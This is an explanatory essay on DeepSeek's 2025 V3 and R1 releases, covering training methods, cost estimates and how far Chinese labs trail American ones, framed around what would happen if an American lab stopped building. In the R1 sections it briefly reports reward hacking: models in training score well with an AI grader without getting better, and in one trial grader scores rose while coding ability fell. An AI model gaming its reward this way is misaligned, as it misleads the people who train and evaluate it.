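# DeepSeek's 2025 releases and what would happen if an American AI lab stopped building

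## What does it mean to ask what would happen if an AI lab stopped building?

A few companies, most of them American, build the most capable AI systems, and some of the people who run them say the technology could end in catastrophe. When critics ask why they build it, a common answer is that others would build it anyway. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, seemed to strengthen that answer around the start of 2025 with two models, V3 and R1, that came close to the best American ones at a low reported cost. Williams (2025) writes in *Winning the Defining Contest* that narratives of American leadership in AI "collapsed in January 2025".

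Whether the answer is good depends on the baseline, which is what would happen if a given lab stopped building. If a lab releases a model in March and a rival would have released an equally capable one in April, the lab has brought that capability forward by a month. Nobody can observe what would have happened if the lab had stopped, so any estimate has to rest on how close the rivals are and what they depend on. The rivals that matter most are usually other frontier labs, which train frontier models, meaning models among the most capable in the world at the time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in early 2023 but no longer was by the end of 2024.

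### Where the claim comes from

Sam Altman made the argument in May 2015, before OpenAI existed. He emailed Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". "If it's going to happen anyway", he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The only rival he named was Google, an American company that also owned the London lab DeepMind.

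China came up two years later in emails between the founders that OpenAI (2024) has since published. Musk forwarded an article about Beijing's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and commented that China would "do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop". His worry differs from Altman's and is in one respect the opposite, because China could not obtain technology that OpenAI never developed.

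Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded, made a more careful case. *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues mainly that organisations that care about safety need large models to study, because the most serious safety problems might only appear in systems near human level. Anthropic admitted that this could backfire if "safety-motivated research accelerates the deployment of dangerous technologies". The argument also seems to depend on the claim that others would build such systems anyway, though it doesn't use those words. If nobody else were going to build them, there would be much less hurry to learn how to make them safe. Anthropic also reasoned from a baseline when it decided what to release. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, kept it for safety research, and began deploying it once the gap between Claude and the best publicly available models had shrunk.

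Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more direct in July 2023. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.* (2023), prepared for a US Senate subcommittee, he raised the question of why to develop the technology if the risks are so severe. He pointed to its benefits and to the safety work that being at the frontier makes possible. He also said that "relinquishing this technology in the United States" would hand its power and its risks to adversaries.

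### One lab, the leading labs, or every American lab

That last reply is about the whole country, but the question Amodei had put to himself was, in effect, about one company: why he and Anthropic develop a technology that he thinks so risky. There are at least three versions of the question, and the likely replacement differs in each:

- One American lab stops. Its customers, investors and staff can go to other American labs. Chinese labs hardly matter here unless one of them is closer behind than the nearest American rival.
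- The few leading labs stop, say OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Attention moves to the American companies just behind them, such as Meta and Musk's company xAI, which have money and chips of their own.
- All American labs stop, most plausibly because a law forces them to. Only then do foreign labs, Chinese ones included, become the main replacement.

DeepSeek's success is therefore direct evidence about a halt by all American labs, but much weaker evidence about a halt by one of them. In every version of the question, other labs might react. People have asked Anthropic whether it would follow if OpenAI and DeepMind shut down or slowed, or whether it sees itself in a race that it must win. If one lab's exit led others to slow down, assuming that everyone else carries on as before would understate the exit's effect.

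Any answer also has two parts: how much later the technology arrives, and who builds it instead and how carefully. The builder can change even if the date doesn't. Suppose five labs are level and the most careful one quits. The next capability may arrive in the same month it would have otherwise, but from a lab that tests it less. If the least careful lab quits instead, the date is again about the same and the world is probably a little safer. The claim that "others would build it anyway" covers whether the technology arrives, but not how soon or who builds it.

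### What a replacement would need

The scarcest ingredient is usually compute, the amount of calculation available for training and running models, which depends mainly on the number and quality of a lab's chips. Amodei told the senators that one can roughly gauge the power of an AI system by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, their speed, and the effectiveness of the algorithms. For a language model there is a standard rule of thumb for training compute: six operations for each parameter (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and each token (a word or piece of a word). Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, applied it to DeepSeek-V2, a model from May 2024 that uses 21 billion of its parameters at a time and trained on 8.1 trillion tokens:

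6 × 21 billion × 8.1 trillion ≈ 10²⁴ operations

Epoch AI's rough estimate for GPT-4 is about twenty times as much. The United States tries to keep this ingredient scarce in China by restricting sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools. Under these export controls, a Chinese lab could not legally buy Nvidia's H100, the chip many American labs used in 2024. The first round of controls came in October 2022, as Williams notes, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

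Labs spend compute in stages. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage, a model learns to predict text. Given "The capital of France is", for example, it learns to predict "Paris". A later stage, reinforcement learning for reasoning, rewards the model for correct final answers. The model might attempt the same maths problem many times, and training strengthens whatever led to the right answer, so the model learns to work through problems at length. OpenAI's o1, from September 2024, was the first prominent model trained this way.

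A follower can build on existing models. One way is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Google made its small Gemini 1.5 Flash this way from the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, and a competitor can try something similar with answers collected from a model it does not own. A follower can also start from an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Nobody can recall such a model after its release. Time reported in November 2024 that Chinese institutions linked to the People's Liberation Army had built a military tool on an old version of Llama. If Meta had stopped building the next day, that version would have stayed in use.

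Seeing that an approach works gives some help even to a follower with no access to the leader's model. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding described this demonstration effect in *What We Get Wrong About AI & China* (2023), in his account of how Chinese companies responded to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model. Their labs had to meet commercial targets, and they could justify spending talent and time on something similar only once a "trajectory has already been established".

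### Why lag and delay differ

A follower's lag is how many months after the leaders it reaches the same capability, while the leaders keep working. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo of November 2023 scored 43%, according to Epoch AI. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 got the same score in June 2024, a lag of about seven months on that test. Single tests are unreliable for such comparisons, so Epoch AI also combines many of them into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the first months of 2026, Epoch AI put the best open-weight models an average of 8 points behind the best closed models. That gap is about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and it amounted to a lag of four months.

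Delay is how much later a capability would arrive if a lab, or a group of labs, stopped. It can't be read off the current lag between labs, because the labs behind may depend on the leaders' progress. *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (Toner, Xiao and Ding, 2023) compares Chinese developers to a slower cyclist coasting in the leaders' slipstream, who would probably lose speed if the leaders did. If every American lab stopped today, a Chinese lab seven months behind might well reach today's American level in seven months, since it would have the example to follow and perhaps the outputs to train on. It would have to develop later capabilities without that help and with fewer chips, so the delay could grow well beyond seven months.

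When only one American lab stops, people usually overestimate the delay. If its nearest American rival is a month behind, the world waits about a month for what the lab would have built, however far behind Chinese labs are. The wait could be even shorter, because most engineers who leave the lab will want to keep working and could join its rivals.

### Who counted as a rival in 2023 and 2024

In September 2023, Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. Microsoft had already put $13 billion into OpenAI, according to Fortune (2023), and Google had put $300 million into Anthropic. The Amazon deal led people concerned with AI safety to argue online about what the world would have looked like without Anthropic.

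One defender of the deal thought that Amazon would otherwise have put its billions into a company with no interest in safety. The defender compared Anthropic to a tax on investors' enthusiasm for AI that funds safety research, and guessed the rate at 50%, with wide uncertainty. A critic answered that without Anthropic, Amazon would probably have had no comparable company to invest in, because Anthropic's founders had been responsible for much of OpenAI's success in scaling up its models and few other people had that experience. Anthropic says that its founding team led the work on GPT-3. The defender asked why a new company couldn't hire such people away from the existing labs.

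Others named xAI and Inflection, two American start-ups, as candidates. Nobody settled whether these had started only because Anthropic's split from OpenAI had intensified the race, or whether ChatGPT would have prompted them anyway. One participant noticed that people were answering different questions, some imagining that Anthropic had turned down Amazon's money and others that it had never existed. The critic's point is strong if we imagine that Anthropic never existed, because a new lab can create some of the competition that it later cites as a reason to continue, but the point is much weaker if we imagine Anthropic stopping after its rivals have become established.

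By October 2024, OpenAI had close rivals. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI's lead over other AI companies has largely vanished*, reported the findings of that year's *State of AI* report, an annual survey by the investor Nathan Benaich. Models from Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta had all matched OpenAI's GPT-4o or narrowly beaten it on some benchmarks, though OpenAI's o1 kept it ahead in reasoning. All of these companies were American, although much of Google DeepMind is in London.

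### How far behind China seemed

Most estimates before V3 put Chinese labs years behind. Toner, Xiao and Ding wrote in June 2023 that the Chinese researchers they had spoken to put their country's language models at least two or three years behind. They were arguing against Altman and others who feared that regulation would let China pull ahead. Ding estimated in the same month that Chinese labs had matched GPT-3 about one and a half to two years after its release. The two estimates can both be right, because Ding's is based on release dates and concerns a model from 2020, while the researchers were giving their impression of the gap after ChatGPT. Ding had also reviewed 26 Chinese language models and found nothing like InstructGPT, the OpenAI work on training with human feedback that led to ChatGPT. This is a reason to think the gap had widened in between.

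In April 2024 Joe Tsai, the chairman of Alibaba, said that China was "probably two years behind" the top models and partly blamed American chip restrictions, as TechNode (2024) reported. In the same interview, according to Le (2024), he predicted that China would eventually learn to make advanced chips itself. After attending Shanghai's big AI conference that July, a writer for Fortune (2024) agreed with Tsai. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, also mentioned the usual figure of one or two years in an interview that summer, later quoted by UTS (2025), but he thought the real gap was between imitation and originality. If he was right, we can't infer much from a lag in years about how long Chinese labs would need to do something that nobody had done yet.

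These were mostly impressions, and Tsai's company had an obvious interest in the chip rules. Test scores suggested that the gap was closing faster. DeepSeek's January 2024 model scored 21% on GPQA Diamond, no better than guessing among four options. By June DeepSeek had matched GPT-4 Turbo's score, although Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reached 56% by then. Late in 2024, *Deepseek*, in the newsletter ChinaTalk, called the company "the Chinese AI lab to watch" because an early R1 model had scored above o1 on several reasoning benchmarks.

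### The baseline in December 2024

An observer in December 2024 would have expected little delay if one American lab had stopped. Four others were at roughly the same level, and even OpenAI's lead in reasoning would have been fair to guess at a few months. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all stopped, Meta and xAI would have been next. How far behind they were depended on the measure. Llama 3.1 405B scored 51% on GPQA Diamond in July 2024, two points above GPT-4o. But an Epoch AI report that Time covered put the best open models about a year behind the closed ones, and Llama 3.1 405B was the first open model to match the original GPT-4, 16 months after GPT-4's release.

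If all American labs had stopped, most people would have expected China to catch up in one or two years. Someone who had read the benchmarks closely would have said that matching existing capabilities would take less than a year, and might have added France as a contender, because the French company Mistral had released a model in July 2024 that equalled GPT-4o's score of 49%. There was no comparable estimate for capabilities that no American lab had yet shown, but followers that relied on American research were expected to slow down without it.

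## What did DeepSeek release, and was it as cheap as reported?

DeepSeek released V3 in the last week of December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. V3 is a general language model, and R1 is a version that DeepSeek trained further to reason. Both are open-weight. DeepSeek put V3's training cost at $5.576 million, which many people compared with the billions that American AI companies were spending. Investors responded to R1 by selling technology stocks, and Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%. Amodei called this reaction baffling in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay from the same month.

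The cost of training a near-frontier model affects how many others could replace a lab that stopped. If $6 million is enough, a great many companies and universities could train one, but only a handful could if it also takes a billion dollars' worth of chips and a team that has already built several such models.

### How V3 works

DeepSeek described the model in unusual detail in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on any one token, through a design called mixture of experts. An ordinary, or dense, model uses all its parameters on every token. Most of V3's layers instead each contain 256 small networks, called experts, and a router that scores how well each expert suits the token. The layer sends the token to the eight highest-scoring experts, plus another that handles every token, and adds up their outputs. Epoch AI's *What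 went into training DeepSeek R1* roughly checks the total by multiplying 58 layers by 256 experts by 44 million parameters per expert, which gives about 653 billion. Nearly all of V3's parameters are therefore in experts that are not used for most tokens.

Without correction, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts, so the others learn little and the chips that hold them sit idle. The usual remedy is to add a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead added an adjustable number to each expert's score. After every training step, it lowered the number slightly for experts that had received too many tokens and raised it slightly for those that had received too few. In a trial on a 229-billion-parameter model, this raised the score on HumanEval, a test of short programming tasks, from 40% to 46%, but lowered the score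 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by about a point.

Mixture of experts reduces the arithmetic a model has to do but moves more data between chips, because the experts sit on different chips and each token's data has to travel to them and back. This was harder on DeepSeek's H800 chips, a version of Nvidia's H100 that calculates just as fast but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. Without special measures, V3's chips would have spent about as much time communicating as calculating. DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four machines and wrote its own scheduling software so that the chips could calculate while data was in transit.

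Three other techniques cut costs or improved the model:

- **Multi-head latent attention.** While a language model writes, it keeps a record of every earlier token (its "keys" and "values") so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new word. In long conversations this record takes up a lot of memory. V3 compresses it into a short vector for each token and stores only that. The price is some extra arithmetic, and the benefit comes mostly when people use the model.
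- **8-bit arithmetic.** Labs usually train with 16-bit numbers. Using 8 bits doubles the theoretical speed of most calculations, but 8-bit numbers cover such a narrow range that one unusually large value can ruin the precision of everything scaled along with it. DeepSeek scaled the numbers in small groups, for instance 128 at a time, and kept sensitive parts such as the router in higher precision. In trials, the model's prediction error stayed within 0.25% of what 16-bit training gave.
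- **Multi-token prediction.** In training, V3 predicts the next two tokens instead of one, so it learns a little more from the same text. In a trial this raised the HumanEval score from 45% to 54% and changed most other scores by less. When V3 writes, its guess at the second token is right 85–90% of the time, which lets it write about 1.8 times as fast.

DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800s in less than two months. The rule of thumb for training compute gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. This is about three times the figure for DeepSeek-V2 and about a sixth of Epoch AI's rough estimate for GPT-4.

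After pretraining, DeepSeek trained V3 on 1.5 million example responses. It generated the responses for maths, code and logic puzzles with the help of an early, internal version of R1, the reasoning model it released to the public a month after V3.

### How good V3 was

DeepSeek ran V3 and three American models through the same tests:

| Test (scores in %) | V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4o (May 2024) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) |
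|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 88.5 | 88.6 | 87.2 | 88.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1 | 51.1 | 49.9 | 65.0 |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 90.2 | 73.8 | 74.6 | 78.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 42.0 | 24.5 | 38.8 | 50.8 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 24.9 | 17.1 | 38.2 | 28.4 |

V3 was clearly better than Llama, the best American open-weight model, and roughly level with GPT-4o. It scored much higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet at maths, but lower at science and software. The R1 examples probably account for much of the maths lead. When DeepSeek trained one of its older models on the same kind of data, that model's MATH-500 score rose from 75% to 83%.

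DeepSeek ran these tests on its own model, but Amodei, who had reason to look for weaknesses, agreed that V3 came close to the best American models on some important tasks. He added that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still much better at others, such as real-world coding, which fits DeepSeek's figures.

### R1-Zero: learning from right and wrong answers

DeepSeek built its reasoning model in two steps. The first produced an experimental model, R1-Zero, which Guo, Yang and colleagues described in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Nature, 2025). They took V3 as it stood after pretraining and used reinforcement learning to train it to reason, with problems whose answers a computer could check, such as maths questions with a single result and programming tasks that came with tests. The model had to write out its reasoning before its answer, and earned a further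 reward for keeping to this format.

Labs usually start teaching a model to reason by having it imitate good solutions. Guo and colleagues skipped this step with R1-Zero because they suspected that human solutions would limit what the model could discover. They also avoided using a second AI model to grade the reasoning, since models in training tend to find ways to score well with such a grader without getting better at the task.

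The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares the model's answers to the same question with one another. Suppose the model tries a question four times and gets it right once. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. Each answer's "advantage" is

advantage = (reward − mean reward) ÷ standard deviation

The correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.43 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.43 ≈ −0.58. Training then makes the correct answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to their advantages. If the model had been right three times out of four, each correct answer would have got +0.58 and the wrong one −1.73, so a rare success or failure affects training more than a common one. If all four answers are right, or all four wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing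 from the question.

In the real training, each step used 32 questions, and the model answered each one 16 times. Two other terms in the formula keep the model from changing too much at once. One limits how much credit a single update can get for making an answer more likely, and the other is a small penalty for drifting from a recent copy of the model.

The older standard method, proximal policy optimization, needs a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict how well each answer will turn out. GRPO doesn't need one. When DeepSeek compared the two methods on a small model, the older one did much worse than GRPO with its usual settings but nearly as well after careful tuning. GRPO's main advantage therefore seems to be that it needs less computing power and less tuning.

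On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, the model's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Human competitors average about 38%. The model also began to write much longer answers, in which it checked its work and tried other approaches. Words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent. Guo and colleagues present this as something the model developed by itself. That is mostly true, but at step 8,200 they doubled the maximum length of an answer, and both length and accuracy jumped.

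R1-Zero also needed a strong model to start from. If a weak model fails a hard question 16 times out of 16, every advantage is zero, so it learns nothing from that question. V3 had already seen a lot of maths and code in pretraining, so it got enough answers right to learn from the rewards. Epoch AI concluded in early 2025 that most of the difficulty in making R1 was getting a good, cheap base model.

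### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese in the middle of an argument. It was also poor at ordinary tasks such as writing. To fix this, DeepSeek went back to the pretrained V3 and trained it in four stages:

1. It trained the model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning.
2. It repeated the reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
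3. It had the resulting model solve many problems, kept the good solutions, and used about 600,000 of them, together with 200,000 examples of other tasks, to train the pretrained V3 afresh.
4. It ran a last round of reinforcement learning, which also rewarded answers that people would find helpful and harmless.

DeepSeek did need an AI grader for that last reward, and used it only in the final 400 steps of the round. In a longer trial, the model's scores from the grader kept rising while it got worse at competitive programming.

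Most of the improvement from R1-Zero to R1 was in usefulness. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where an AI judge compares answers to everyday requests, the score rose from 25% to 88%. The AIME score rose by only two points, and the GPQA Diamond score fell from 76% to 72%. R1-Zero, the simple experiment with right and wrong answers, already had nearly all of R1's reasoning ability.

R1 was about as good as OpenAI's o1, which OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME against o1's 79.2%, and 49.2% on SWE-bench Verified against o1's 48.9%. o1 was ahead on GPQA Diamond (75.7% to 71.5%) and far ahead on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions (47% to 30%). Epoch AI counted 11 results DeepSeek had quoted for both models and found o1 ahead in six. Two of those six are scores for the same programming contests, so counting the contests once gives a tie. Epoch AI still thought o1 was probably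 a little better overall, because labs tend to publish comparisons that favor their own models.

The difference in price was much larger. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for o1, and DeepSeek charged $2.20 for R1. Epoch AI attributed most of the gap to profit margins, since DeepSeek seemed to be selling close to cost. R1's low price is therefore weak evidence about how efficient the model is, and even weaker evidence about what it cost to train.

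### Where the $5.576 million comes from

Pretraining used 14.8 trillion tokens, and each trillion took 2,048 chips about 3.7 days, or roughly 180,000 chip-hours. DeepSeek added the chip-hours for the later stages and multiplied the total by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. It estimated R1's cost the same way in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), which appeared eight months after the model.

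| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 in total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating training examples for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **Added by R1** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |
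| **Both** | **2,935,000** | **$5,870,000** |

The second total led to headlines such as CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. That figure covers only the cost of turning V3 into R1, so someone starting from nothing would have had to pay for V3 as well.

Before DeepSeek published the R1 figure, Epoch AI had estimated it at about $1 million. Epoch AI had assumed, from DeepSeek's earlier work, that the model wrote about 65,000 answers per training step, but it wrote only 512. That is over a hundred times fewer, yet R1-Zero cost only about five times less than the estimate, so DeepSeek's chips probably did far less useful work per hour in this stage than in pretraining.

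### Is the number believable?

When V3 came out, some people suspected DeepSeek of hiding chips or costs. Epoch AI found this implausible. If DeepSeek described V3's size and training data accurately, 2,048 H800s needed to run at only about 23% of their theoretical speed to finish in the reported time. That rate is unimpressive, probably because of the traffic between the model's experts, and Epoch AI thought the run looked, if anything, expensive for a model of this design.

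In *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (November 2025), Press made a separate estimate by putting V3's published dimensions into general formulas for training compute. He got 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the reported 2.8 million. His cost estimate was $2.9 million because he assumed a much lower price per hour than DeepSeek did. He called the agreement "remarkably good", but part of it seems to be luck. He assumed that V3 mostly trained on passages of 32,000 tokens, whereas DeepSeek used passages of about 4,000 for nearly all of pretraining. Correcting this lowers the estimate to about 1.6 million hours, which is still the right order of magnitude but makes DeepSeek's figure look too high.

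Both checks rely on DeepSeek's own figure for the amount of training data. Outsiders can download V3 and count its parameters, but they can't verify how many tokens it was trained on. If DeepSeek secretly used three times as much text, the true cost would be about three times as high. There is no evidence that it did, and 14.8 trillion tokens is normal for a model of this size. Amodei also pointed out that outsiders couldn't verify the amount of data, but he accepted the reported $6 million.

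### What the number leaves out

The figure is for one successful training run at a notional rent. DeepSeek stated in the technical report that it excluded earlier research and experiments, though many of the people who repeated the number left that out. The main omissions are:

- **Experiments.** The technical report describes trials of multi-token prediction, load balancing and 8-bit arithmetic on models about the size of V2, each with a comparison run. By the same rule of thumb, these would have taken about 5 × 10²³ operations if no two trials shared a run. That is already a sixth of V3's pretraining, and it covers only the experiments that DeepSeek chose to report.
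- **Failed runs and earlier models.** V3 depends on techniques that DeepSeek first worked out for V2. Before R1, it also tried its reinforcement learning on a model of 30 billion parameters, using a different kind of chip, and the $294,000 doesn't include that.
- **Staff.** The Nature paper has more than 150 authors.
- **Data.** DeepSeek had to collect and filter trillions of tokens and pay people to check some of the training examples.
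- **Owning the chips.** A company that buys a cluster pays for all of it in advance, including the hours when it stands idle.

Outsiders have tried to estimate DeepSeek's total spending. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates*, an early-2025 report by a firm that studies the chip industry, estimates that DeepSeek's servers cost about $1.6 billion and that running them cost another $944 million. OODA Loop's *DeepSeek Debates* summarises the same analysis but gives a lower figure of about $1.3 billion for servers, including more than $500 million for the AI chips. Amodei started from reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H100 and H800, and guessed that they had cost around $1 billion.

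None of these figures comes from DeepSeek, and they differ by hundreds of millions of dollars. But they all value the company's equipment at about a billion dollars, around 200 times the widely reported training cost. DeepSeek shared this equipment with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that Liang Wenfeng also founded, which used some of it for trading. If the count of 50,000 chips is right, training V3 used about 4% of them for two months.

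DeepSeek's chips also served customers, ran experiments and trained other models, and the company still had them afterwards, so it would be wrong to count a billion dollars as the cost of V3 alone. In early 2025, people mistakenly compared the cost of one training run in China with the total spending of American companies. Comparing like with like, Amodei said that DeepSeek had perhaps a half to a third as many chips as the major American AI companies, so its total spending was "not vastly different" from theirs.

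### Why V3 took so much less than Llama

Meta published the chip-hours for Llama 3.1 405B, so its training run can be compared with V3's. Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, a catalogue page that reproduces Meta's figures, gives 30.84 million H100 hours for the 405B model. That is 11 times as many hours as V3 took, and at $2 an hour it would have cost about $62 million. Even the much smaller and weaker Llama 3.1 70B took 7 million hours.

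Most of the gap in chip-hours between V3 and the 405B Llama model comes from Llama's dense design, which uses all 405 billion parameters on every token, 11 times as many as V3 uses. Both models trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens, so the gap is almost exactly what one would expect from the difference in active parameters. DeepSeek's other savings seem to have done little more than offset the extra traffic between experts.

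Meta chose a dense model over a mixture of experts to make training as stable as possible, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). DeepSeek took the riskier mixture-of-experts approach and got it to work without having to restart the run.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, are cautious about the factor of 11 because the two models differ in chips and in much else. They prefer an older estimate of about 7 for the benefit of mixture of experts alone, which comes from a Google experiment that held compute per token constant. They also argue that the technique helps mainly in very large models, trained with more than 10²³ operations. If that is right, much of DeepSeek's saving was available only to groups that already had a lot of compute.

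### Was V3 just on trend?

Amodei argued that V3's low cost was unsurprising. AI companies constantly find ways to train equally good models for less, and he guessed that the cost of a given level of capability was falling about fourfold each year. A model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o should therefore have cost a third or a quarter as much by January 2025. He estimated that V3 was worse than those models by a factor of about two in effective compute, so an eightfold saving would have been "totally normal". He disclosed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train, and concluded that V3 was "on-trend at best and probably not even that".

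Amodei was not a neutral judge. He runs a competitor of DeepSeek, and he wrote his essay to defend the export controls, which would have looked pointless if a Chinese company had made chips much less important. He also relied on Sonnet's cost and its performance against V3 on internal tests, which only Anthropic could check. His calculation is therefore worth redoing.

If "a few $10M's" means $20–50 million, V3 cost 3.6 to 9 times less than Sonnet, or 5.4 times less if Sonnet cost $30 million. The expected saving depends on the time between the two training runs. Amodei assumed a gap of one year to get his factor of 8, but elsewhere in the essay he put it at 7–10 months. The next table uses the shorter gap and keeps his assumption that V3 was weaker by a factor of two.

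| Yearly fall in cost | Where the rate comes from | Expected saving for V3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7× | A 2020 paper by Amodei's former team, algorithms only | 2.7–3.1× |
| 4× | Amodei's guess, January 2025 | 4.5–6.3× |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues, December 2025, algorithms only | 5.7–8.9× |

At Amodei's rate, the expected saving is smaller than he claimed, but a saving of 5.4 is in the middle of the range. The most recent estimate in the table, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025), supports him more strongly. It puts gains in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year, and at that rate V3 was slightly behind the trend unless Sonnet cost more than about $30 million. Only the 2020 rate makes V3 look exceptional, and Amodei thought progress had sped up a great deal since then.

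The weakest part of the argument is the factor of two for V3's lower quality. Without it, the expected saving at Amodei's rate is a factor of only 2.2–3.2, which would put V3 well ahead of the trend. On DeepSeek's tests, V3 beat Sonnet at maths and lost at software, so there is a case for a smaller adjustment or none. Some adjustment seems fair, because independent observers also thought the American labs were ahead. In early 2025, Epoch AI's best guess was that DeepSeek was about six months behind them in software efficiency.

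V3 was therefore probably close to the trend, perhaps a little ahead of it. It looked like a breakthrough partly because the public could compare it with Meta, which had published its chip-hours and chosen an expensive design, but not with OpenAI or Anthropic, which had not disclosed their costs. Amodei did think it was new for a Chinese company to be the first to show the expected savings.

He also wrote that R1 had probably been very cheap to make once V3 existed, because reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 still brought huge gains. DeepSeek confirmed in September that R1 had been cheap, giving the cost as $294,000. He expected the cheap period to be short, since companies were already working to raise their spending on reinforcement learning to hundreds of millions of dollars and more.

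### Who could have done the same?

A newcomer with $6 million in December 2024 could have rented 2,048 chips for two months, but it would have had no money left for a second attempt or for the staff to make the first one work. It would also have needed software to manage traffic between the model's experts, a way to train in 8 bits without ruining the model, and a filtered collection of 14.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek had spent at least a year working on these over several earlier models. It could also afford failed attempts. Sanderson and colleagues quote Liang as saying that money had "never been the problem", and that the problem was getting advanced chips.

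So the releases showed that even a Chinese company few people in the West had heard of could get close to the frontier, given very good engineers, thousands of chips and something like a billion dollars of equipment. They did not show that any group with $6 million could reach it. DeepSeek may also have had some help from American models, since OpenAI reportedly suspected that it had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models.

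The releases did make it much cheaper to follow DeepSeek. Once it had published V3's parameters and its method, another group with a few hundred suitable chips could skip the $5.6 million and try to repeat the $294,000 step. Many researchers tried the idea, at least on smaller models. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that almost all work on reinforcement learning for language models in 2025 might have drawn on R1 in some way (*Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, 2025). But a group that starts from V3 gets a model about as good as R1, which was near the frontier in January 2025 but not for long afterward.

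DeepSeek's releases therefore added one serious company, and probably a few more, to the list of possible replacements for an American lab that stopped building. If V3 was roughly on trend, its savings didn't depend on a secret that only DeepSeek had, and other Chinese companies with similar money and skill were probably close to making them too.

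## How far behind American models have Chinese models been since then?

Since R1, estimates of how far Chinese models lag behind American ones have ranged from about two months to about ten. Much of the spread comes from how people measured the lag. Estimates based on public tests are usually two to six months, and those based on tests whose questions the labs haven't seen tend to be longer.

Most of these estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones, but this has made little difference since R1. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the American institute Ai2, included a timeline of key open models in a lecture, *Open Language Models* (2026). From R1 to August 2026, every model on it was Chinese except OpenAI's gpt-oss. Chinese companies also have closed models, but these don't seem to be better than their open ones. On the Epoch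 Capabilities Index (ECI), where Epoch AI gives GPT-5 a score of 150, Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 149 in spring 2026. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a few weeks later, scored 152.

### How test scores become months

In May 2026 two researchers published a comparison of closed and open models on 17 benchmarks. They set thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open model crossing it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds on 12 September 2024, and R1 crossed the same ones on 20 January 2025, so the researchers measured the gap in January 2025 as 130 days, or 4.3 months. If the same two models were the first to cross several thresholds on one benchmark, the researchers counted the pair once. They also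 dropped a threshold if a strong model that was never tested on that benchmark would probably have crossed it first. This left about 110 measurements.

Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private ones, whose questions are not publicly available. The gap on both kinds was smallest around the time of R1 and had grown since. The researchers repeated the analysis with only Chinese open models, and the results from July 2024 onwards were basically the same.

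The figure from private tests may be somewhat too high. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and faulty set-ups at those companies can lower the scores. OpenAI also had access to FrontierMath, one of the private tests, which could have helped closed models cross its thresholds early.

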